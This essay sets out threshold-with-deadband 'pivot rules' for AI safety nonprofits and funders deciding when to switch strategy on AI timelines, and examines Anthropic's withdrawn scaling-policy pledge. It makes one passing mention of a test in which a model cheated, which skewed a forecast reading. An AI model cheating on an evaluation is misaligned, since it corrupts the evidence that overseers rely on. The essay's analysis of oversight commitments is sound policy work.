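The rule below is for an invented nonprofit with ten staff. Switching plans wastes about a month of its output, and the wrong plan achieves half as much as the right one. By the earlier formula, a switch loses the same output as spending 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 months on the wrong plan.

| Clause | What the organisation does | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
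| Signal | Records its probability that AI will be able to automate AI research within five years, using a written definition | The running example |
| Forecasters | Takes the median of five forecasters, at least two of them outsiders, who answer separately in the same week each quarter | Earlier estimate of one forecaster's noise |
| On threshold | Starts the short-horizon plan above 75 per cent | Cost of switching |
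| Off threshold | Ends the short-horizon plan below 25 per cent | Cost of switching |
| Delay timer | Acts only if three new forecasters, four weeks later, also give a median past the threshold | Judgement: time needed to check the evidence |
| Minimum stay | Keeps a new plan for nine months, unless both readings are above 90 or below 10 per cent and favour the other plan | Time to a first useful result; 15 points is nearly twice the usual largest error |
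| What changes | Moves eight of the ten staff and all uncommitted money within six weeks | Judgement: two people can keep the other plan alive |
| Correction | Reverses a switch at once if it rested on a faulty reading | Practice with threatened species and fish stocks |
| Override | Lets the board delay or bring forward a switch by a two-thirds vote, for at most two quarters | Judgement |
| Review | Reviews the rule every January, and lets it lapse after two years unless the board renews it | Length of the short-horizon plan |

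In the earlier example of switching costs, the best thresholds were 73 and 27 per cent for a one-month cost, and 82 and 18 for a three-month cost. For a two-month cost, they fall between these, at about 78 and 22. The organisation narrows the gap to 75 and 25 because it takes readings quarterly. These numbers depend on that example's other assumptions, including that the world changes state about once every four years. An organisation that expects more frequent changes should recalculate them.

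With a 50-point gap between the thresholds, small errors in the readings can't reverse a switch on their own. If readings err by up to 8 points, the true probability has to move by more than 50 − 16 = 34 points between a switch and its reversal. Using the median of several forecasts reduces the error. If each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 3.9 points and the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the median of five is about 2.1 points.

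The delay timer therefore serves mainly to give staff time to find faults larger than ordinary noise, such as a benchmark that has changed its tasks or a test in which the model cheated. Waiting three months for the next quarterly reading would be too long for a plan that has to produce results in two years. The new forecasters should look at the evidence behind the first reading before they answer, so that they don't repeat its errors.

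If a quarterly reading is missing, the organisation keeps its current plan and tries again to get the reading within a month. It should agree on this default in advance, since a reading is most likely to be missing in a confusing quarter, when staff will also disagree most about what to do.

The override needs the strictest wording, because a board could use it to give in to donor pressure. Within two weeks of voting to override the rule, the board should publish what evidence it thinks the signal doesn't capture, what it expects the next two readings to be, and what would prove it wrong. The organisation can later compare those predictions with the readings, and if the board has repeatedly predicted a rise that didn't happen, it has a poor case for overriding the rule again.

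The board can change the thresholds at the January review, but the new ones take effect only after two more quarterly readings, so that it can't avoid an unwelcome switch by moving a threshold just before the signal reaches it. At the review, the board also checks the forecasters' fixed-date probabilities for excess movement, compares the time lost to any switch with the two-month estimate, and considers whether the signal still measures what matters for the choice of plan. Unemployment had stopped doing so for the central banks that based thresholds on it.

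### Running the rule for three years

The next table applies the rule to an invented series, which swings more than a real forecast probably would in three years so that it reaches both thresholds. The single-threshold rule switches whenever a quarterly reading crosses 50 per cent, without requiring confirmation. Both rules start on the long-horizon plan.

| Quarter | Reading (%) | Confirmation (%) | Single threshold at 50 | Pivot rule |
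|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 | – | long | long |
| 2 | 53 | – | short | long |
| 3 | 48 | – | long | long |
| 4 | 77 | 59 | short | long |
| 5 | 47 | – | long | long |
| 6 | 64 | – | short | long |
| 7 | 78 | 80 | short | short |
| 8 | 81 | – | short | short |
| 9 | 63 | – | short | short |
| 10 | 43 | – | long | short |
| 11 | 24 | 29 | long | short |
| 12 | 19 | 18 | long | long |

The pivot rule produces two switches, compared with six under the single threshold. In quarter 4, the confirmation prevents a switch. This could happen if the first forecasters had relied on a test result that the testers later withdrew, and the new forecasters had noticed. In quarter 11, the confirmation delays the return by a quarter, although the first reading was right about the direction. The minimum stay never affects the result.

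The pivot rule is also slower. It starts the short-horizon plan a quarter later than the single threshold's last start, and ends it two quarters later. Confirmation adds another month each time. To compare the rules fairly, we can assume the probabilities are correct, using the confirmation where there is one. In quarter 6, for example, an organisation on the long-horizon plan has a 64 per cent chance of being on the wrong plan, so it loses an expected 0.64 quarters.

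| | Expected time on the wrong plan | Lost to switching | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 50 | 12.9 months | 12 months | 24.9 months |
| Pivot rule | 17.4 months | 4 months | 21.4 months |

Under the pivot rule, the organisation spends about four and a half months longer on the wrong plan than under the single threshold, but it switches four fewer times. On this series, the pivot rule does better only if each switch sets the organisation back more than about 1.1 months. An organisation that can change plan in a week would have done better with the single threshold. One invented series can't show which rule is better in general, but an organisation can run the same comparison on its own past forecasts before it adopts a rule.

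### What a funder should add

When a funder changes plan, much of the cost falls on grantees who have hired staff and signed leases in reliance on its support. A funder should tell grantees its thresholds and send them each quarter's reading so that they can see a change coming. It should also give them a notice period, such as six months, between a confirmed switch and the first cut to their funding.

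The simplest way to protect grantees is to honour every existing grant and apply the new plan only to new money. But this is slow. Suppose grants last two years and their end dates are evenly spread, so one-eighth of them expire each quarter. If the funder also keeps a fifth of its budget uncommitted, the share it can spend on the new plan after n quarters is

20% + 80% × n/8

It has 20 per cent available immediately, 40 per cent after six months and 60 per cent after a year. The full budget becomes available only after two years, by which time the short-horizon plan should already have produced its results. A larger reserve would speed this up, but would leave less money for work in the meantime.

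An exit grant is faster. The funder ends a grant early but pays the grantee for a further period, so that the grantee can finish work that is nearly done, publish its results or find other support. Suppose a funder with a budget of £10 million a year moves £6 million of annual grants and pays six months' funding to each grantee that loses support. The exit grants come to £3 million. If half of that money produces something useful, the funder wastes £1.5 million, or 1.8 months of its budget. If the wrong plan achieves half as much as the right one, that waste equals the loss from 3.6 months on the wrong plan. The funder's thresholds should then be slightly further apart than the 82 and 18 that suit a three-month loss.

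A funder that pays its grantees' transition costs counts those costs when deciding whether to switch strategy. A funder that cuts grantees off without notice leaves this loss out of its calculation, so the first funder may look more reluctant to switch by comparison.

Cheap preparation makes a switch less disruptive. At a lower threshold, say 60 per cent, the funder can draft a call for proposals, find reviewers and talk to possible grantees, without yet moving any money. This step needs an off threshold too. If the funder stops preparing at 45 per cent, the chance that a forecast starting at 60 reaches 75 before it falls to 45 is

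(60 − 45) / (75 − 45) = 1/2

This follows from the earlier result that a rational forecaster's probability has no predictable drift. The average of the two end points, weighted by probability, must equal the starting point, and 60 is halfway between 45 and 75. Preparation will be useful about half the time, so it is worthwhile if, when the switch comes, it saves more than twice its cost. The calculation is approximate because a forecast can jump past a threshold and the five-year window moves forward each quarter.

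In the invented series, the faulty reading would have started preparation in quarter 4. The signal never fell below 45 per cent before quarter 7, so the funder would still have been ready when the real switch came. To prepare for switching back, it could start when the signal falls below 40 and stop if it rises above 55.

### Staggered thresholds and the Preisach model

A funder with many programmes can give each one its own on and off thresholds, so that they don't all have to switch at once. The physicist Ferenc Preisach used the same idea in 1935 to model magnets. His model treats a magnet as many tiny two-threshold switches. Because they flip at different field strengths, the magnet as a whole responds almost smoothly to a changing magnetic field.

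For a funder, the model is

short-horizon spending = sum of (programme's budget × its state)

where the state is 1 if the programme is on the short-horizon plan and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the funder has ten programmes of £1 million each. Their on thresholds are 66, 68, 70 and so on up to 84 per cent. Each off threshold is 100 minus the on threshold, so they run from 34 down to 16. The programmes with the narrowest gaps should be the ones that are cheapest to move. By the earlier results, thresholds of 66 and 34 suit a programme that loses a little over a week when it switches, and thresholds of 84 and 16 suit one that loses about four months.

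The next table follows the signal through several turns, starting with every programme on the long-horizon plan.

| Signal (%) | Short-horizon spending, staggered thresholds | Short-horizon spending, all programmes at 75 and 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | £0 | £0 |
| 71 | £3 million | £0 |
| 65 | £3 million | £0 |
| 77 | £6 million | £10 million |
| 31 | £4 million | £10 million |
| 71 | £6 million | £10 million |
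| 21 | £0 | £0 |

When the signal first reaches 71, the three programmes with on thresholds of 66, 68 and 70 switch. The second time it reaches 71, six programmes are on the short-horizon plan, because three more had switched at 77 and the fall to 31 wasn't large enough to switch them back. The funder's total spending therefore shows hysteresis, as each programme does. The fall to 21 switches every programme back, so the next rise will begin as the first one did.

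Staggering also limits the damage from small errors. Misreading the signal by 4 points could move the whole £10 million if the programmes shared thresholds, but would usually move about £2 million if their thresholds were 2 points apart. Staggering helps less against large errors, because the on thresholds span only 18 points and a reading 20 points too high could cross every programme's threshold.

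The same model describes a field with many funders. If they all copied the thresholds of 75 and 25 and watched similar forecasts, a grantee could lose all its funders in the same quarter. Publishing thresholds would let funders notice this risk in advance. Funders that work out thresholds from their own switching costs should usually arrive at different numbers, so they wouldn't have to coordinate to spread them out.

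A programme that needs a minimum size should still switch as a whole, so the funder should set different thresholds for different programmes rather than split each programme into small pieces.

### Signs that a rule is badly set

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts about thresholds for deciding when an AI system needs more safeguards. Participants generally agreed that a threshold should be justified, be verifiable by outsiders and allow for uncertainty. They also worried about conflicts of interest, because a company may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold. The survey didn't ask directly whether thresholds were a good tool, and some participants doubted that they were.

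A safety organisation has conflicts of interest too. Staff whose jobs depend on the long-horizon plan may unintentionally give lower forecasts, and a funder's favourite grantees may argue for a delay. The checklist below includes signs of these conflicts as well as faults in the numbers.

| Sign | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two opposite switches within a year, with no major news between them | The gap is too narrow for the signal's errors | Re-estimate the errors and set the gap wider than twice their usual limit |
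| The signal hasn't come near either threshold in years, although staff have changed their minds | The thresholds are out of reach | Run the rule on past readings, then recalculate the thresholds or replace the signal |
| Forecasts move far more than the fall in uncertainty justifies | Individual readings are noisy | Add independent forecasters before adding a longer average |
| The signal jumps when a benchmark changes its tasks | The definition isn't fixed | Track the old and new versions together for several quarters |
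| Staff start the new plan informally before the rule switches | The delay is too long, or they don't trust the signal | Find out which, and shorten the timer only if delay is the problem |
| A year after a switch, spending looks much the same | Old commitments are blocking the change | Keep a larger reserve or use exit grants |
| Every override favours the same plan | The thresholds misstate the costs, or the board has a conflict of interest | Recalculate the costs and add an outside member to the vote |
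| The board moves a threshold just as the signal approaches it | The board is avoiding an unwelcome switch | Delay the effect of any change by two readings |
| The return condition is "when we are confident" | Nobody can check whether the organisation has met it | Name a test and a date for deciding again |
| Only one person can reproduce the reading | The signal is hard to verify | Publish the question, the method and each forecaster's answer |

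## Where the engineering analogy fails

A thermostat that switches 20 times a day makes more than 7,000 switches a year, so an engineer can measure how often it goes wrong and adjust it. An AI safety organisation may switch plans only twice in a decade, so several of the warning signs in the checklist above would take years to notice.

### Too few switches to tune the rule

An organisation that is wrong half the time has a one in four chance of getting its first two switches right. By the usual 95 per cent standard, two correct switches rule out only error rates above 78 per cent. Showing that the error rate is below 10 per cent would take 29 correct switches in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5 per cent. In the earlier example of switching costs, the best rule switched about every 4.8 years, so 29 switches would take about 140 years.

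Even a few dozen cases give only a rough estimate of the share of alarms that are false. US regulators wrongly declared 20 of 55 fish stocks overfished. If those cases were independent, the underlying share could be anywhere from about 25 to 50 per cent.

Evidence about past decisions can also arrive too late to use. Anthropic (2026) supported a large laboratory trial because quick tests could no longer show whether its models posed a low or a high biological risk. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

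However, an organisation can check the parts of its rule without waiting for switches. Five forecasters who each answer 20 short questions a quarter produce 400 forecasts a year, enough for a fair estimate of their noise. The organisation can then simulate the rule with that noise, and with other values in case the estimate is wrong. The next table shows the simulated share of time the organisation spends on the wrong plan in the earlier two-regime example, with averages of 45 and 55 per cent and noise of 4 points.

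| Thresholds (on / off) | Assumptions correct | Noise really 8 points | Averages really 47 and 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 10.6% | 26.6% | 22.7% |
| 54 / 46 | 4.9% | 20.5% | 13.7% |
| 56 / 44 | 7.1% | 18.5% | 16.0% |
| 60 / 40 | 23.0% | 17.9% | 35.5% |

The 54/46 rule is the best in two columns and within three points of the best in the other, so the organisation could choose it without knowing which column is correct. But every column assumes that the world has exactly two regimes and that the signal differs between them. A simulation built on these assumptions can't show whether they are false.

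Tests on past data avoid that problem, but there isn't much past data. METR's time horizons since 2019 cover about 30 quarters, and the trend has been upward throughout, so they can show when a rule would have started the short-horizon plan but give almost no evidence about when it would have ended it. An organisation that tries 20 pairs of thresholds on a single series will find one that looks good by luck. It's safer to choose the thresholds by simulation and use the past data only to catch obvious faults, such as a rule that would have switched every year.

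These substitutes only partly repair the rule. They can show whether the forecasters are noisy and whether the thresholds suit that noise, but not whether the short-horizon plan was the right response to short timelines. The organisation may never find out whether it was.

### People can read the rule

Forecasters, grantees and rivals can read a published pivot rule, and some of them have reasons to influence the result. A thermostat doesn't have this problem, because a room can't change its behaviour in response to the thresholds. Economists have studied the problem since the 1970s. According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. According to the Lucas critique, which the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976, a relationship measured under one policy may not hold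 under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes.

Anthropic's safety policy gives an example of the pressure that Goodhart's law describes. Until February 2026, the policy required the company to introduce very costly safeguards or even pause if a model reached certain capability thresholds. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. A grantee whose funding depends on short timelines has the opposite incentive, to make every new result sound dramatic.

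The Lucas critique also weakens the tests on past data. An organisation may have measured its forecasters' noise at 3.9 points when their forecasts did not affect funding. Once a forecast above 75 per cent can lead to the reassignment of eight of ten staff, the same forecasters may shade their answers, and the old noise estimate would then be too low.

Using a median limits the damage when two of five forecasters give answers that are far too low. The median is then the lowest of the other three answers, which is on average 3.3 points below the true value, however extreme the two low answers are. If those two forecasters each lowered their answers by 20 points, the mean would fall by 8. But three forecasters acting together could set the median to any value they liked, so the pivot rule in the previous section should require three outsiders instead of two.

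Keeping the thresholds secret would make the signal harder to manipulate, but then grantees couldn't prepare for a switch and outsiders couldn't check it. It would be better to publish the rule and keep the forecasters' names private until they have answered.

A large pivot can also change the signal without anyone trying to manipulate it. If a major funder starts a short-horizon plan, forecasters may take this as evidence that timelines are short. The feedback in a Schmitt trigger changes only the threshold, but here the switch changes the input, which can make other organisations switch too.

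Staggered thresholds don't always prevent one piece of news from making every funder switch. Suppose ten funders' thresholds for switching on are 2 points apart, starting at 66 per cent, and each switch raises everyone's forecast by 3 points. A forecast just above 66 makes the first funder switch, which raises the forecast past 69, above the second funder's threshold of 68, and so on until all ten have switched. If each switch raised the forecast by only 1 point, the chain would stop after the first funder. Forecasters can break the chain by ignoring a funder's switch if they have already counted the evidence behind it.

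Even without a chain reaction, organisations that watch the same forecast make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose each of five funders has a 10 per cent chance of making a false switch in any given year. If their errors are independent, all five will switch wrongly in the same year about once in 100,000 years. If they share a forecast and thresholds, this will happen about once in ten years. The average number of mistaken funders is the same in both cases, but when they share a forecast and thresholds, a whole field of research could lose its funding at once.

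Sharing forecasts does help, because averaging five independent ones cuts the noise by more than half. Funders can keep most of this benefit by sharing their data and reasoning, while each sets its own thresholds and takes at least one reading of its own.

Rivals respond as well. Williams and Freund worry that other AI companies will cite Anthropic's change of policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says that when recruits join because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

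A small nonprofit can probably ignore its effect on rivals, but a large funder or an AI company can't, and no choice of thresholds will remove the effect. At best, before switching, it can ask those affected how they would respond and include their answers in the expected loss.

### When time runs out

Engineers can assume that a thermostat will run for many years, but a choice between AI strategies has a deadline. After very capable AI arrives, it may be too late for either strategy to help. Waiting nine months to confirm a reading uses up 7.5 per cent of a ten-year horizon but 37.5 per cent of a two-year one, which is a reason to act sooner when timelines are short. But as the deadline approaches, an organisation also has less time to recover a fixed switching cost, which is a reason not to switch at all.

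A small model shows how these effects combine. Let p be the probability that the new plan is right, T the years left and c the cost of a switch, measured in years on the wrong plan. The switch is permanent, and after a wait of D years the organisation will learn for certain which plan is right. Compared with staying on the old plan,

switching now gains (2p − 1) × T − c on average

waiting gains p × (T − D − c) on average

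because an organisation that waits will switch only if the new plan turns out to be right. Switching now is better if

p > (T + c)/(T + D + c)

When T is no more than D + c, too little time is left for a later switch to be worthwhile, so the organisation should switch now if p is above 1/2 + c/(2T) and never switch otherwise. The table assumes a nine-month wait and three months lost to switching.

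| Time left | Share used up by the wait | Switch at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7.5% | 93% |
| 5 years | 15% | 88% |
| 2 years | 37.5% | 75% |
| 1 year | 75% | 63% |
| 6 months | all of it | 75% |
| 3 months | all of it | never |

As the time left falls from ten years to one, the organisation should need less confidence to act. Waiting loses at most nine months in every row, but the mistake it might prevent does less harm when fewer years remain. With less than a year left, the switching cost matters most and the required confidence rises again. With three months left, even a switch that is certain to be right only breaks even.

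If the organisation can switch back by giving up another three months, the required probability becomes 63 per cent whenever more than a year is left. Long confirmation periods therefore make most sense for switches that an organisation can't reverse.

The earlier formula for a permanent switch can allow for an unknown deadline. If the deadline arrives at random with a constant yearly rate h, the value of the switch becomes (2p − 1)/(2f + d + h), where f is the rate at which the world changes state and d is the discount rate. With h at 0.5, which means two years left on average, the break-even point in the earlier example rises from 59 to 66 per cent. The loss from switching at which a switch is never worthwhile falls from 16 months to less than 10.

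This makes deadlines the easiest of these problems to fix. At each yearly review, the organisation can recalculate its thresholds based on how much time it thinks is left, shorten its delay timer and set a date after which it will no longer switch.

AI companies have to make similar calculations. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead.

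Anthropic also adopted a delay timer. It will wait 14 days before using an advanced new model to help build its successors. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and presents the shorter period as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors.

### Unforeseen states and switches with no way back

The designer of a thermostat knows in advance that a room can be too warm or too cold. The running example similarly allows only for short or long timelines. But a government might ban training more capable models, or AI systems might become good enough to do most safety research themselves. The timeline signal could then be at 95 per cent while neither plan made sense.

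AI companies' safety policies show how quickly a list of foreseen states goes out of date. Painter recalls that some early policies covered models that could copy themselves across the internet and fund themselves through fraud. He has since become more worried about models that automate AI research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the same change. In October 2024, 13 months after publishing the first version, the company turned its self-replication threshold into a trigger for further tests and added a threshold for AI research.

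The tests may stop working too. Painter explains that companies have mostly argued that their models are safe because they fail difficult tasks, and that this argument weakens as the models pass them. He suggests that future thresholds may have to use other evidence, such as how people use the models or incident reports.

No rule can cover every situation in advance, but it can include a check for situations it misses. The organisation could ask its forecasters each quarter for the probability that neither plan fits the situation. If the median answer exceeded, say, 20 per cent, the rule would stop applying and the board would meet within two weeks to reconsider both plans. This would only partly fix the problem, because the board would know when to reconsider but would still have to work out what to do.

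Some switches also destroy what the organisation would need to switch back. Researchers who lose their jobs take other jobs, and partners who felt misled may not return. In the deadline model, with ten years left, a reversible switch requires 63 per cent confidence and a permanent one requires 93 per cent.

Permanent stakes don't always justify waiting, because waiting can also be irreversible. A legislature may be willing to consider an AI bill for only six months, and an organisation that spends those months confirming its forecast loses that opportunity. Before adopting a rule, an organisation should list what it couldn't get back after either switching or staying.

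Keeping some staff on the old plan can preserve some of these options. In the previous section's rule, two of the ten staff stay on the old plan, which achieves half as much as the new one if the new plan is right. This loses 10 per cent (0.2 × 0.5) of the organisation's output, or 3.6 months' worth over three years. With a 50 per cent chance of needing the old plan again, the organisation gains from keeping the two people on it if this would save more than 7.2 months of rebuilding. Two researchers can preserve knowledge and contacts, but not an organisation's reputation for keeping its word.

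### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Unlike a circuit, an organisation is run by people who have their own interests and can usually rewrite its rules. The best-documented example among AI companies is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In September 2023, the company pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, it removed that pledge and the accompanying duty to pause.

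One reason Anthropic gave was that its capability thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". When a model came close to a threshold, the company introduced the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, it doubted that it could meet the highest security requirements alone, and cited a RAND report that called the strictest standard "currently not possible".

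Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others kept going, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and published a list of safety goals that it described as non-binding. It will still delay development in some situations. For example, if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This return condition has no deadband, so a small change in Anthropic's view of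 its rivals could end the delay. Anthropic also judges the size of its lead itself.

Many critics accepted Anthropic's reasoning and still thought it had broken its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had relied on the pledge and that breaking it made future cooperation harder, both with Anthropic and between companies and governments. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka also calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he believes people who break promises should be held accountable.

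Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that he never had the slightest faith in the policy. Mowshowitz thinks it was better to admit the change in advance than to break the pledge quietly at the last moment.

The old policy contained a warning that Williams and Freund point to, an escape clause in a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. They think the company gave the impression that the pledge was binding and didn't correct that impression. They were rather negative about the change at first but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment that Anthropic wouldn't keep.

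They also describe how the starting point changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. A company unsure what its rivals are doing therefore keeps the stronger safeguards under the old policy and the weaker ones under the new.

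The pledge still had some value. Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it introduced in May 2025. The rule influenced the company when compliance was difficult but feasible, but it did not last until the company reached a level at which compliance might have meant falling behind its competitors. A safety organisation should therefore ask whether it would still follow its rule at the worst moment the rule might apply and, if not, write a less demanding one.

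The timing of an earlier change shows another weakness. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard they included so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that misuse by large numbers of users was a more likely route to harm than theft by a few employees. That may be right, but when a change arrives just as the rule takes effect, outsiders can't easily tell whether it fixes a mistake or just makes the rule easier to meet. The pivot rule makes new thresholds wait two readings before they apply, which would at least have separated the change from the activation.

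Frequent changes cause a similar problem. The changelog in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in 34 months, four of them between April and July 2026. Changes need approval from the company's board, which consults a separate trust, but they can take effect the day Anthropic publishes them.

A public record helps outsiders judge these changes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives each safety goal that the company has completed or significantly changed. One entry shows the original wording of a goal for testing the company's safeguards, the target date (1 January 2027) and the completion date (6 October 2026). A pivot rule should have a similar archive that also covers abandoned thresholds and the reasons for dropping them. An archive wouldn't stop people from rewriting the rule in their own interest, but it would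 make it harder to do so unnoticed.

### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgement

The main argument for a fixed rule is that people under pressure can usually find a reason to make an exception. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Painter raised this concern about Anthropic's new policy. He feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company without clear thresholds accepts one small increase in risk after another.

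The main argument for judgement is that rules are only as good as their authors' foresight. Anthropic's recent behaviour gives this some support. In November 2026, nine months after dropping its pledge, the company delayed training although no rule required it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei saying that no specific incident had prompted the decision.

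This partly tests the critics' predictions. In his post on the withdrawn pledge, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Whether six weeks counts is debatable, particularly as Anthropic decides when the delay ends. In a later post, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also doubts that the company would notice if it could no longer build AI safely, which it would have to do to keep its promise to stop in that case.

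The pivot rule's override clause combines the two approaches by making the rule a default that the board can set aside if it gives written reasons. How well this works depends on which cases the board picks. Suppose the rule is right in 80 per cent of decisions and the board overrides one decision in five. If the rule would have been right in only 40 per cent of the overridden cases, the overrides raise overall accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent. If the board picks its cases no better than chance, accuracy falls to 68 per cent.

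When both kinds of mistake do equal harm, an override helps only if the rule is more likely to be wrong than right in that case. General doubts about the rule aren't enough, so the written reasons should include what makes this case different. Good reasons include a change in how the signal is calculated, a situation that neither plan fits, or an opportunity that will close before the delay timer runs out. A downside that the organisation expected when it wrote the rule isn't a good reason, because the thresholds should already account for it.

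The organisation has to record its assumptions when it adopts the rule so that it can later tell old reasons from new ones. Anthropic says it had hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by the time its models reached the higher thresholds. If it had made this an explicit condition of the pledge and said what it would do if the condition failed, critics would have had less reason to accuse it of breaking a promise. An organisation that reserves the right to override its rule should say publicly that the rule is a default, especially when describing it to grantees and prospective staff, who may make plans that depend on it.
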